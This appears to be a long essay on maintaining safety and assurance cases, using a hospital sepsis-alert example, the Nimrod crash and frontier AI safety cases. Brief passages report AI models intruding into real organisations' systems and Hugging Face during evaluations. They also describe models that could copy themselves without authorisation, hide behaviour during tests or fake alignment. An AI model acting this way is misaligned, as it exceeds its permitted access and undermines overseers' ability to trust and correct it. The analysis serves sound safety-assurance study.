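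An assumption about context can also be false from the start. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests it had told them were simulations without internet access. Anthropic faults the models for disregarding signs that the systems were real. But according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

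### Watching for an assumption to fail

Assumptions can become false over time. Leveson proposes giving each safety-critical assumption a leading indicator, a warning sign that the assumption has failed or is becoming dangerously weak. The record for each indicator includes the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. Someone must also be responsible for the checks.

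The 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, shows why the last point matters. The arrangements for preventing collisions relied on the assumptions that two controllers would be on duty, that pilots would obey TCAS if it contradicted a controller, and that airlines would train them to do so. At the Swiss centre handling the two aircraft, the first assumption had been false at night for some time. The airline involved had long failed to train its pilots to follow TCAS over a controller, and nobody had checked whether pilots were following it in practice. As Leveson notes, each broken assumption could have served as a warning, but apparently nobody had the job of verifying the training, or whoever had it was not doing it.

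No organisation can monitor every assumption, so it has to choose which ones to watch. Leveson would choose those that could plausibly fail during the system's life, without estimating how likely they are to fail, because such estimates can be badly wrong. Boeing estimated one battery incident per ten million flight hours on the 787, but two occurred in the first 52,000 hours. Asking only whether an assumption could plausibly fail produces a longer list, but many of the items need little attention. An early version of the method, applied to the management of the Space Shuttle programme, identified about 250 risks, most of which did not need continual assessment. The programme was already collecting 600 measurements a month, none of which had helped to predict the loss of the shuttle Columbia.

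The evidence that the method works is limited. At a water treatment plant, researchers using a related technique found 43 warning signs. The staff already used six of them, and the plant adopted 14 of the 43. This suggests the managers found the signs useful, but it doesn't show that the signs prevented accidents. Leveson describes her experience with TCAS as anecdotal and asks for more careful evaluation.

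The hospital's record might look like this:

| Item | Entry for night staffing |
|---|---|
| Assumption | At least four nurses are at work on each adult ward all night, on all but one night a month |
| Early sign | By noon, fewer than four nurses have confirmed for the next night |
| Later sign | A second short night in the same month |
| Check | The rota every day at noon, and badge records and a call to each ward every Monday |
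| Watcher | The clinical safety officer's deputy, who does not manage the nursing budget |
| Action | Book an agency nurse, or else admit no more than 20 patients to the ward |

The limit is 20 because, as before, each patient needs about four and a half minutes of nursing time every half hour, and three nurses can provide 90 minutes. Leveson uses the term "hedging action" for a measure that prepares for the failure of an assumption. A shaping action, such as paying nurses more for night shifts, is meant to keep the assumption true. She also recommends signposts, which are foreseeable changes that trigger a planned review. The hospital could use the opening of a new ward as a signpost, because the ward would compete for the same nurses.

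### Tracing a change through the argument

Suppose the deputy's records show one short night on each ward in January, one in February and six in March. The hospital has to work out which claims this affects. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, describe a two-phase procedure for an argument drawn in GSN. In the damage phase, the person responsible for the case recognises the change, marks the element it affects with a cross and follows the connections to see which claims may have lost their support. In the recovery phase, the same person chooses a repair and works back down from the highest damaged claim to the evidence.

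If a test report turns out to be wrong, it casts doubt upward on every claim that relies on it. A wrong assumption or piece of context also casts doubt downward on everything beneath the claim it applies to, because everything there was true only in that context. Kelly and McDermid intend these rules to be pessimistic. An engineer uses them to find every claim that the change might affect, then decides which ones it does affect.

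The hospital attached its staffing assumption to claim 1, so all the subclaims come under suspicion. The safety officer can clear the one about the vendor's updates and the one about the regulator's warnings, because neither depends on who is on duty at night. Kelly and McDermid recommend writing down the reason for each such decision, since a mistaken "no impact" could hide the main consequence of a change. Four subclaims remain in doubt:

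- Claim 1.1, that staff already reached 80%, rests on a December trial with four nurses on each ward.
- Claim 1.2, that nurses respond promptly to alerts, assumes that they have time to do so.
- Claim 1.3 has the committee act when alerts exceed 50 per 1,000 patients, but three nurses may need a lower limit.
- Claim 1.8, that feedback arrives in time, relies on readings every 30 minutes.

The officer then checks how this doubt affects the higher claims in the assurance case. If every later step takes its full allowance, a 48-minute round makes the assessment late for about 27% of patients who would otherwise have been assessed on time. The hospital expected staff to assess 160 of 200 sepsis patients promptly over six months. If one night in five stayed short-staffed, about 17 of the 200 would fall ill on a short-staffed ward at night, and about four of these would now be assessed too late.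 That lowers the number assessed promptly to 156, or 78%. If doctors treat 95% of those patients in time, 74% of all sepsis patients receive timely treatment, which is below the 75% required by the hospital's top claim.

A difference of four patients can do this because the argument had no margin. Kelly and McDermid describe a nuclear reactor protection system that has to respond within five seconds. Software analysis gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest time in tests was 2.4. The engineers later discover a flaw in the tool that produced the analysis. The claims higher in the argument are unaffected, because the tests still support the response time claim with more than two seconds to spare.

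The hospital has several possible repairs, and each has a drawback:

- Lowering the target for claim 1 to 78% would make it true but would not save the top claim.
- Limiting both claims to nights with four nurses would be honest, but patients on the other nights would have no assurance at all.
- Measuring how three nurses actually perform might show that they do better than the calculation suggests, but it would take months to find enough patients.
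- Admitting no more than 20 patients to a short-staffed ward would restore the 30-minute rounds, but some people would wait longer in the emergency department, where the claim doesn't apply and nobody would count the harm.

A repair is also a change, so the officer has to trace its effects too. With this method, the officer can trace only the connections that somebody has drawn. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that one piece of evidence may depend on another without any line between them. If the hospital calculated its response times from the December rota and recorded this only in a spreadsheet, the diagram would not show that the response times depend on the rota.

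### Cases that update from operating data

The deputy took until the end of March to notice a problem that began on the first short nights. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Denney, Pai and Habli proposed a faster approach that connects monitoring of a working system to the argument about its safety. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, similarly requires developers to collect possible violations of their safety claims systematically, as *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains.

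*Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a 2023 slide deck by Denney, Menzies and Pai, contrasts this with a traditional view that if an argument needs an update once the system is in operation, it was invalid to begin with. Kelly and McDermid take nearly the opposite position. They argue that people usually write a safety case before anyone has used the system, so it contains predictions, and operating experience will almost inevitably correct some of them. Their view suits the ward better, because the December argument was reasonable when the hospital wrote it and the nurses left later.

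Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, build an indicator from a metric, a threshold, and the period or number of uses over which the metric is measured. For an aircraft that taxis by itself, one indicator sets a limit of one departure from the side of the runway per million taxi operations. Other indicators track whether each protective measure works as often as assumed in the risk assessment, and these can reveal a problem long before an aircraft leaves the runway.

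They need such indicators because of what they call practical drift, a gradual loosening of practice, as when nurses get used to entering vital signs late. An airport might let aircraft stray further from the centre line in good weather to clear the runway faster, and nobody would see this as a violation as long as no accident followed. The ward's response times could also drift unnoticed. If the hospital has eight adult wards, four extra late assessments in six months means about one a year on each ward, and no ward manager would recognise that as a pattern.

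Counting short nights is therefore more useful than waiting for late assessments, but the method of counting matters. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, divide an assessor's opinion of a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. With *r* observations in favour of the claim and *s* against, the starting values are:

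belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

In January and February, a ward had four nurses on 57 nights and fewer on two, which gives a belief of 57/61, or 0.93, that a given night is fully staffed. In March, it had 25 full nights and six short ones, so short nights rose from one in 30 to almost one in five. If the hospital pools the counts, belief falls only to 82/92, or 0.89, because the 59 earlier nights outnumber the 31 in March.

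To avoid this delay, Herd and colleagues add a penalty. Belief in the claim rises gradually while an indicator stays within its threshold. When the indicator crosses the threshold, the method immediately moves some of that belief to disbelief. They accept that this departs from the standard rules of probability and chose it because it responds quickly. It also makes the result harder to interpret as the chance that the claim is true.

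They tested the method on software that detects traffic cones at roadworks in a driving simulator. The simulator records the position of every cone, so it can count the ones the software misses. A ward has no such list of patients with sepsis until doctors review the notes weeks later. The hospital could reassess night staffing every morning, but claim 1 only about once a month. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which studies robots that work alongside people, reports that practical applications of dynamic safety cases are still scarce. It treats monitoring, assessing and updating as separate matters. A hospital might find monitoring easy but have nobody to update the case.

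### Who can withdraw a claim

Kelly and McDermid regard a system's operators as the owners of its safety case, with a duty to maintain it. They quote British railway regulations of 1994 that required whoever prepared a safety case to revise it "whenever it is appropriate". That wording leaves open who decides when revision is appropriate, and on a hospital ward someone must be able to make that decision at any hour.

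The hospital could separate three powers. Anyone, including a student nurse, may report that an assumption has failed. The manager on duty may suspend the claim without waiting for a meeting. Only a senior executive may restore it, based on the evidence and with the agreement of someone who doesn't manage the wards, because the executive may be saving money by leaving night shifts unfilled. Leveson similarly suggests that an independent organisation may have to do the monitoring and act on the results. She also wants the plan of action written before an assumption fails, because people have more reason to deny the failure afterwards.

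While the claim is suspended, nobody may rely on it to make another decision. The hospital could keep using the tool, since patients might be worse off without it, but it would tell the regulator and have nurses check the patients at highest risk by hand. The safety committee could not lower the threshold until the claim was valid again.

If nobody withdraws the claim, others will keep relying on it. Suppose the deputy reports the six short nights to both the ward manager and the safety officer, and each assumes the other will act. In May the committee reads in the assurance case that every ward has four nurses, so it lowers the threshold for surgical patients. This sends more alerts to nurses who already can't finish their rounds.

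Something similar happened before the 1984 gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Leveson recounts that an audit two years earlier had found many of the safety devices inoperable or inadequate, and that the company did not make sure anyone corrected the faults. When the plant turned off the refrigeration for its most dangerous chemical, it abandoned the assumption that the chemical would be kept cool, and it raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound to match.

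The hospital can protect itself against inaction by making the claim expire. Each Monday, the deputy confirms in writing that the staffing assumption still holds. If no confirmation has arrived by Tuesday noon, the claim is suspended until one does. A forgotten signature would cause an unnecessary suspension, which is a nuisance but easy to fix. Too many suspensions would be more serious, because staff would learn to ignore them as they did false alerts, so the assumption allows each ward one short night a month.

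## Connecting claims about an AI model to claims about the system around it

The vendor can test its sepsis model on thousands of old patient records, but the result is limited to how the model performs on those records. On the invented ward, a tool that caught 90% of sepsis cases led to timely treatment for only 51% of patients, because its false alerts made nurses less responsive to it. To use the vendor's result, the hospital needs an argument connecting the model's performance on records to the treatment of patients on the ward. That argument is harder to write when the tool contains a general-purpose model whose developer did not have hospitals in mind.

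### What a test of a model leaves out

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) treat benchmark scores, measures of bias and robustness to altered inputs as properties of a component. They consider good results necessary for responsible design but insufficient by themselves to establish safety, even when one very large model performs most of the system's functions.

A model can score well at the wrong task. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States. It used patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Testing how accurately the model predicted costs would not have revealed this error.

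A component's good record in one system can also be misleading evidence about its safety in another. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem of the 737 MAX-8 had performed well in a military tanker aircraft, and that this was sufficient evidence that it was safe. But the MAX-8 version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

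Even the ranking of models may not carry over to new conditions. Habli and colleagues describe a comparison of six neural networks that classify small photographs. On clear images, their accuracy ranged from 47% to 85%. When the researchers added haze, the networks lost accuracy at different rates, and which one was most accurate depended on how thick the haze was.

A test that finds no dangerous ability has a further weakness, because it covers only the abilities the testers managed to bring out. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what a model can do after training it. Its behaviour can change with the wording of a request, further training or the software around it. A company that builds on another firm's model may also receive a new version without notice.

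Finding a dangerous ability in a model doesn't show that the model will cause harm either. As Habli and colleagues note, a model that can explain how to make a known biological weapon causes harm only if somebody has the motive and the materials to act on the explanation.

### The four modules of the BIG argument

Habli and colleagues designed the BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) to connect such results to the rest of a safety case. It has four modules. In outline, they exchange the following:

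| Module | Main claim | What it passes down | What it passes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The distribution of benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy is fair | Which risks are acceptable, and to whom | |
| System safety | The system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life | Safety requirements for the model, and the environment in which it must meet them | The risks that remain |
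| Purpose-specific model | The model meets its requirements in that environment | What it needs from any general-purpose model underneath | Test results and known limits |
| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes | | Evidence about dangerous abilities and safeguards |

The ethics module uses PRAISE, the template whose central claim concerns who benefits and who bears the risk. Several system modules can support it. For example, an aviation service with AI on the ground and in the air might need one system module for the ground and another for the air.

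The patterns for the system module come from SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), another method from the University of York. The assurance case's author has to support two separate claims: that the system is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context, and that it is sufficiently safe outside it. For the first, the author identifies hazardous scenarios and develops requirements and operating limits for them, starting with the whole system and working down to its parts.

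Those requirements may be no use outside the context, because nobody derived them for the new conditions. Suppose the children's ward is full and a ten-year-old spends the night on one of the hospital's adult wards. The sepsis model was trained only on data from adults, so the tool should detect the patient's age and display a warning that it isn't monitoring this child. Without the warning, the nurse may take the absence of an alert to mean that the child shows no signs of sepsis. The evidence for this claim would come from tests with patients the tool was never designed for, and from checks that nurses then watch those patients themselves, because another year of good results with adults wouldn't support it.

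The system module can also reduce what the model has to achieve. For example, an AI component that stabilises a drone might command a sudden change of direction. If a simple monitor blocks such commands, the component contributes less to the risk of collision, and the argument for it may not have to be as demanding. A monitor can also hand control to an older method when the AI performs badly, provided it can detect the poor performance. Habli and colleagues warn that this detection is difficult with image recognition, because the system has no correct answer on board to compare with the AI's output.

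For models with one purpose, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides argument patterns and a process for producing the evidence. The process begins by tracing how the model could contribute to each hazard, so the people who train it know which errors matter.

A purpose-specific model may in turn rely on a general-purpose one. Suppose a later version of the sepsis tool uses another company's language model to read the nurses' notes. That company might have strong evidence that its model can't help anyone make a weapon. The hospital would still need to test the model on nurses' notes to find out how often it misreads "no sign of infection" as a sign of infection.

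### From a missed fire to a neural network

In Habli and colleagues' wildfire example, a neural network on board a satellite detects fires in satellite images and sends their locations to a ground station. To limit the hazard of a missed fire, the service must identify 95% of the active fires its instrument captures. That figure applies to the whole service, so somebody has to work out what the network itself must achieve. The figures below are invented.

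Suppose the radio link delivers 99% of alerts and the staff at the ground station pass on 98% of those. If the steps fail independently, the network must detect 0.95 / (0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 98% of the fires. Automatic forwarding that passes on 99.9% of alerts would lower the figure to 96%, which may be cheaper than improving the network. With the staff still in place, the 98% goes through the six stages of AMLAS:

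1. **Scoping.** The network contributes to the hazard if it overlooks a fire.
2. **Requirements.** It must detect 98% of the fires in the images.
3. **Data.** The images must include fires of every size, in the proportions found in the region.
4. **Learning.** Training must penalise a missed fire heavily enough.
5. **Verification.** The network must reach 98% on images that played no part in its training.
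6. **Deployment.** It must do the same on the satellite's own computer and camera.

A mistake at the third stage can invalidate the result of the fifth. Suppose the test images show 900 large fires and 100 small ones, and the network passes by finding 896 of the large fires and 86 of the small ones, or 98.2% overall. If 40% of the fires in the region are small, the network will find only about 94% of all fires there, and the service will report 91% of them. Because the trace starts from a missed fire, a reviewer has a reason to ask about small fires, which are also the ones a quick response is most likely to stop.

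Some requirements hardly depend on the network. The service must also report a fire within three hours of its start. If the satellite passes over every twelve hours, the service can meet that limit only for fires that start in the three hours before a pass, a quarter of the total. Even a perfect network couldn't get the rest reported in time, so the operator would need more satellites.

Habli and colleagues follow a second hazard all the way into a model's training. The model, a research system, recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can be dangerous. In 2,160 cases, doctors made a large change (more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute) 3% of the time, but the model recommended one 35% of the time. The researchers added a penalty to its training:

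penalty = *λ* × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows with the excess above that, and *λ* sets its weight. The retrained model also uses the relative change in dose in place of one of the original inputs. On the same cases, it recommended large changes 8% of the time.

This is an improvement, but two things changed at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The model still recommends large changes almost three times as often as doctors make them. Whether 8% is acceptable depends on which patients get these recommendations and whether a doctor would notice, so that question has to be answered in the system module.

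### The case for starting from the model

The wildfire argument works because the satellite's purpose is known. Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, can't rely on a single known use. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) therefore begin with what the model can do. *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, develops this approach further.

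This choice makes sense partly because a company that gives millions of people access to one model can't list all their uses, since customers keep inventing new ones. If the company can show that no available method gets the model to help build a biological weapon, the claim covers a hospital, a school and a would-be attacker's laptop without a separate argument for each. The choice also leaves the testing to the company, which can do it. No hospital has the expertise to test for help with weapons, and it would be wasteful for a thousand hospitals to try.

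Some harms do not depend on any customer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a model that sets up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company that built it, or tries to corrupt its successor. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A safety case that began with the released product would have come too late to prevent that break-in.

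Habli and colleagues describe a scheme by Clymer and colleagues in which the developer's argument depends on how dangerous the model's abilities are. At the lowest level, the developer argues that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. For a more capable model, the developer argues that outside controls would stop it from causing one, that the model is trustworthy, or that a credible AI adviser can oversee it.

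Habli and colleagues accept much of this. They compare dangerous abilities to a common cause failure, a single fault that can defeat many systems at once. They want developers to show with high confidence that, for instance, a model does not hide its behaviour during tests, and to assess the model's safety in use once the context is known.

The argument from inability is the simplest, but it becomes harder to support as models improve. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied on the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, explains in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the model had already reached the ceiling on most of the relevant tests, so the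 claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

By August the claim was even weaker. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible, since an early warning should come before serious danger. But a developer near the threshold can no longer rely on its models being unable to cause a catastrophe, and needs evidence about its controls and the people who operate them.

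### The objections from safety engineering

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that frontier AI safety cases take their name from an engineering practice but use too few of its methods. Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues justify safety cases for AI partly by the practice's record in other industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record is no longer a reason to adopt safety cases if the methods differ too much.

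Their main complaint is that these cases deal mostly with the decision to release a model. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and not crashing in tests is only part of the evidence. They argue that a frontier AI case should likewise cover choices about training data and methods, and continue after release until the developer retires the model.

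Hilton and colleagues suggest separate cases for stages of development such as pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Feakins and colleagues object that this splits up stages that affect one another. The objection seems too strong, because engineers can safely divide an argument if the case also covers the links between the parts. For example, removing documents about weapons from the training data changes what a later test of the model's refusals can establish. A case with one module for the data and one for the refusals would miss that effect unless it also had a module for the link between them.

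Feakins and colleagues are more persuasive about organisations. They read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about organisational culture matter only for less capable systems, and suggest that the opposite may be true. If a model is capable enough to need constant monitoring, safety depends on whether somebody responds to the monitor's alarms, including at night.

Their other main objection is that these cases do not identify hazards systematically. Clymer and colleagues limit catastrophes to events such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that has learned a slightly wrong goal is a hazard only when the expected damage passes this threshold, and who decides. The threshold also excludes lesser harms, such as the psychological effects of a model that flatters its users.

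A developer could answer that STPA distinguishes losses from hazards. Stakeholders may choose to consider only catastrophic losses. A wrongly learned goal is then a hazard if it could lead to such a loss in a worst-case environment, even if it has done little damage so far. This answer settles what counts as a hazard but still lacks a documented search from each loss back to the hazards and the people who control them.

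Feakins and colleagues also find faults in how some of the arguments are drawn. One template, by Goemans and colleagues, connects the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" to evidence with no reasoning step in between. For such a sweeping claim, a reviewer needs to see that step most.

The top claim in their example is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument covers two dangerous events: the model helps somebody with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it only pretends to share its developers' aims. Each event has branches for development, deployment and the period afterwards. In the weapons branch, the developer can't remove every relevant fact from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds further safeguards for when that fails. A named person then has to accept the remaining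 risk or pay to reduce it.

The example shows how to cover a model's whole life. But Feakins and colleagues chose the two events as illustrations, so the example doesn't demonstrate the systematic search for hazards that they find missing elsewhere.

Practice has since moved towards their first objection. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability bring new complexity.

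Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to finished cases, because they argue for a conclusion about risk and METR has tested parts of the argument. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had argued in 2025 that developers should publish risk reports instead of safety cases, because he thought safety cases had bad effects on people's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case should itself collect evidence about risk throughout development. On that view, whether a document is called a risk report or a safety case matters less than whether outsiders can challenge its argument. To challenge claims about a company's own conduct, outsiders need access inside the company.

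### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider with access to a finished model can test its answers, but can't see who responds to an alarm. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and norms as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs and how staff react to worrying behaviour. Published documents are a poor guide to these procedures and norms because they don't name an owner for some safety tasks. An evaluator inside the company could ask who does those tasks and then check the records.

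Until recently, evaluators had to accept strict terms. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the account before publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic made no redactions, but readers would not have seen a vetoed review.

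In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the reason: the company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions. OpenAI followed in November with pilots involving Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ:

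- **METR at Anthropic.** Six people use the company's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic may redact non-public information, and METR may disclose that it has done so.
- **Apollo Research at OpenAI.** Six people work there for four months with access limited to an agreed scope, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out. OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.
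- **Transluce at OpenAI.** For six weeks, staff whom OpenAI has approved examine a handful of models, selected internal tests and safety case documents. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists two main limits on publication: OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilot falls short of the promise.

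The restrictions limit claims about the organisation most. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Yet staff are often the only people who know how the work differs from the written procedure. An engineer might mention that the night team usually ignores a certain alarm. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and no log records it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. The ban on publishing results about internal models also keeps Transluce from reporting on the setting where a model could do harm before its release.

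Redaction has already limited what readers can check. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. A second reader would be most useful where evidence has several plausible interpretations, as much of the redacted evidence did.

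In an assurance case, such a report supports the claim that competent people saw the evidence and reached a certain conclusion. To accept the conclusion itself, a reader also has to believe that the evaluators were independent and saw what mattered. The pilot's terms partly support this. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It will also give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Giving the same version to a regulator would be a stronger check, because a regulator is outside the organisation under examination.

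Evaluators could also gather organisational evidence that can be published without helping competitors build a model. With the company's agreement, they could trigger a simulated alarm on a Sunday night, much as the hospital sends a test alert at the change of shift, and record how long someone with the authority to pause a training run takes to do so.

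## Whether assurance cases make systems safer

An assurance case costs money that a hospital could spend on another nurse, so besides convincing a reader, it should lead somebody to find and remove a danger, or keep a dangerous system from running. The best-documented failure to do either involved a military aircraft.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had ignited on a hot-air duct in a compartment low in the fuselage. The fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, though it could have come from a leaking pipe coupling.

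Engineers had created the danger in three steps. They fitted the duct in about 1969, connected an extra air-conditioning unit to it in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. To catch such hazards, regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft from September 2002. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's project team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

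The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which the British regulator of military flying wrote for later authors, lists where the document departed from the aircraft:

| Claim in the safety case | Actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| The compartment has a system to detect and suppress fire | It had neither |
| The hot-air duct operates only while the engines start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
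| Insulation covers the hot ducts | There were gaps, some parts were bare, and some insulation was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | There were 30 leaks a year by 1988, and one a fortnight by 2006 |

If the leak rate applies to a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would take 30 million flying hours, or about 3,400 aircraft flying continuously, but the RAF had only a few dozen Nimrods. The safety case also omitted a valve just ahead of the compartment that could release fuel during refuelling. Crews already knew from experience that the fuel could run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through the joints.

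BAE Systems had listed the fatal hazard as H73, but it left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including H73. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately hid the scale of this from its customer at the handover meetings in 2004. The project team did not read the reports carefully and later classified H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that almost nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, knew that the safety case existed. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

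Haddon-Cave says the analysis became paperwork because people generally assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. The ministry was also under pressure to save money. A 1998 report had warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on the Nimrod fleet, but the ministry's logistics organisation still adopted a goal of cutting its costs by 20% in five years. Repeated reorganisations also distracted its staff from safety.

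### A case that leaves out its own authors

The Nimrod argument covered only the aircraft, so nobody had to support a claim that reports of leaks reached the people who assessed the hazards, or that someone had read the contractor's work before signing it. In STAMP's terms, the project team's process model was that the aircraft was safe, and the feedback that could have corrected it never entered the analysis. An auditor could have refuted both claims in a day by asking the engineers at Kinloss about leaks and asking the project team whether anyone had read the contractor's reports.

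Writing such claims down would not have been enough, because people who sign reports they haven't read would sign these claims too. The evidence for them has to come from someone outside the team that wrote the case. QinetiQ was formally independent in its work on the Nimrod, but that didn't guarantee such evidence.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. This is plausible, because H73 was already on the list and somebody only had to examine it properly. But we can't tell from one accident how often competent safety cases prevent accidents, or how often bad ones do no harm.

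Witnesses at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash described the same faults, criticising safety cases written by outside consultants and audits that followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice. Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces write their own safety cases, with a major role for front-line staff, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. The name "risk case" was not widely adopted. The Military Aviation Authority later found that many safety cases were still collections of evidence with no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

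### Leveson's objections and the replies

Leveson studied safety cases after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were proposing them for American offshore drilling. She set out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised them in a 2014 message to the System Safety Mailing List.

Her main objection is confirmation bias, which she expects to affect reviewers as much as authors. Hobbs (2015) agrees in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

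Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore regime, answered in a review of Leveson's paper (2011, revised 2014) that this is why the British and Australian regimes rely so heavily on the regulator to challenge each case. Another member of the mailing list argued that prescriptive regulation is just as vulnerable, because developers still select which facts to show the regulator. Leveson replied that applicants who must follow a set process don't get to select the facts.

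Prescription reduces the room for bias but doesn't remove it. A rule such as "test every valve" leaves little to judgment, but a required hazard analysis still leaves people to decide which hazards are credible and how serious they are. The Nimrod project team made that kind of decision when it classified hazard H73 as tolerable. Wilkinson's answer depends on a regulator with the skill and time to challenge the case, and Leveson doubts that most countries can provide one.

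She writes that applicants may choose their own form of argument, so the regulator needs people who can judge every form. One European regulator told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for his colleagues to understand, so they accepted probability calculations. She asked how they could know whether the calculations were even reasonable, and he had no answer.

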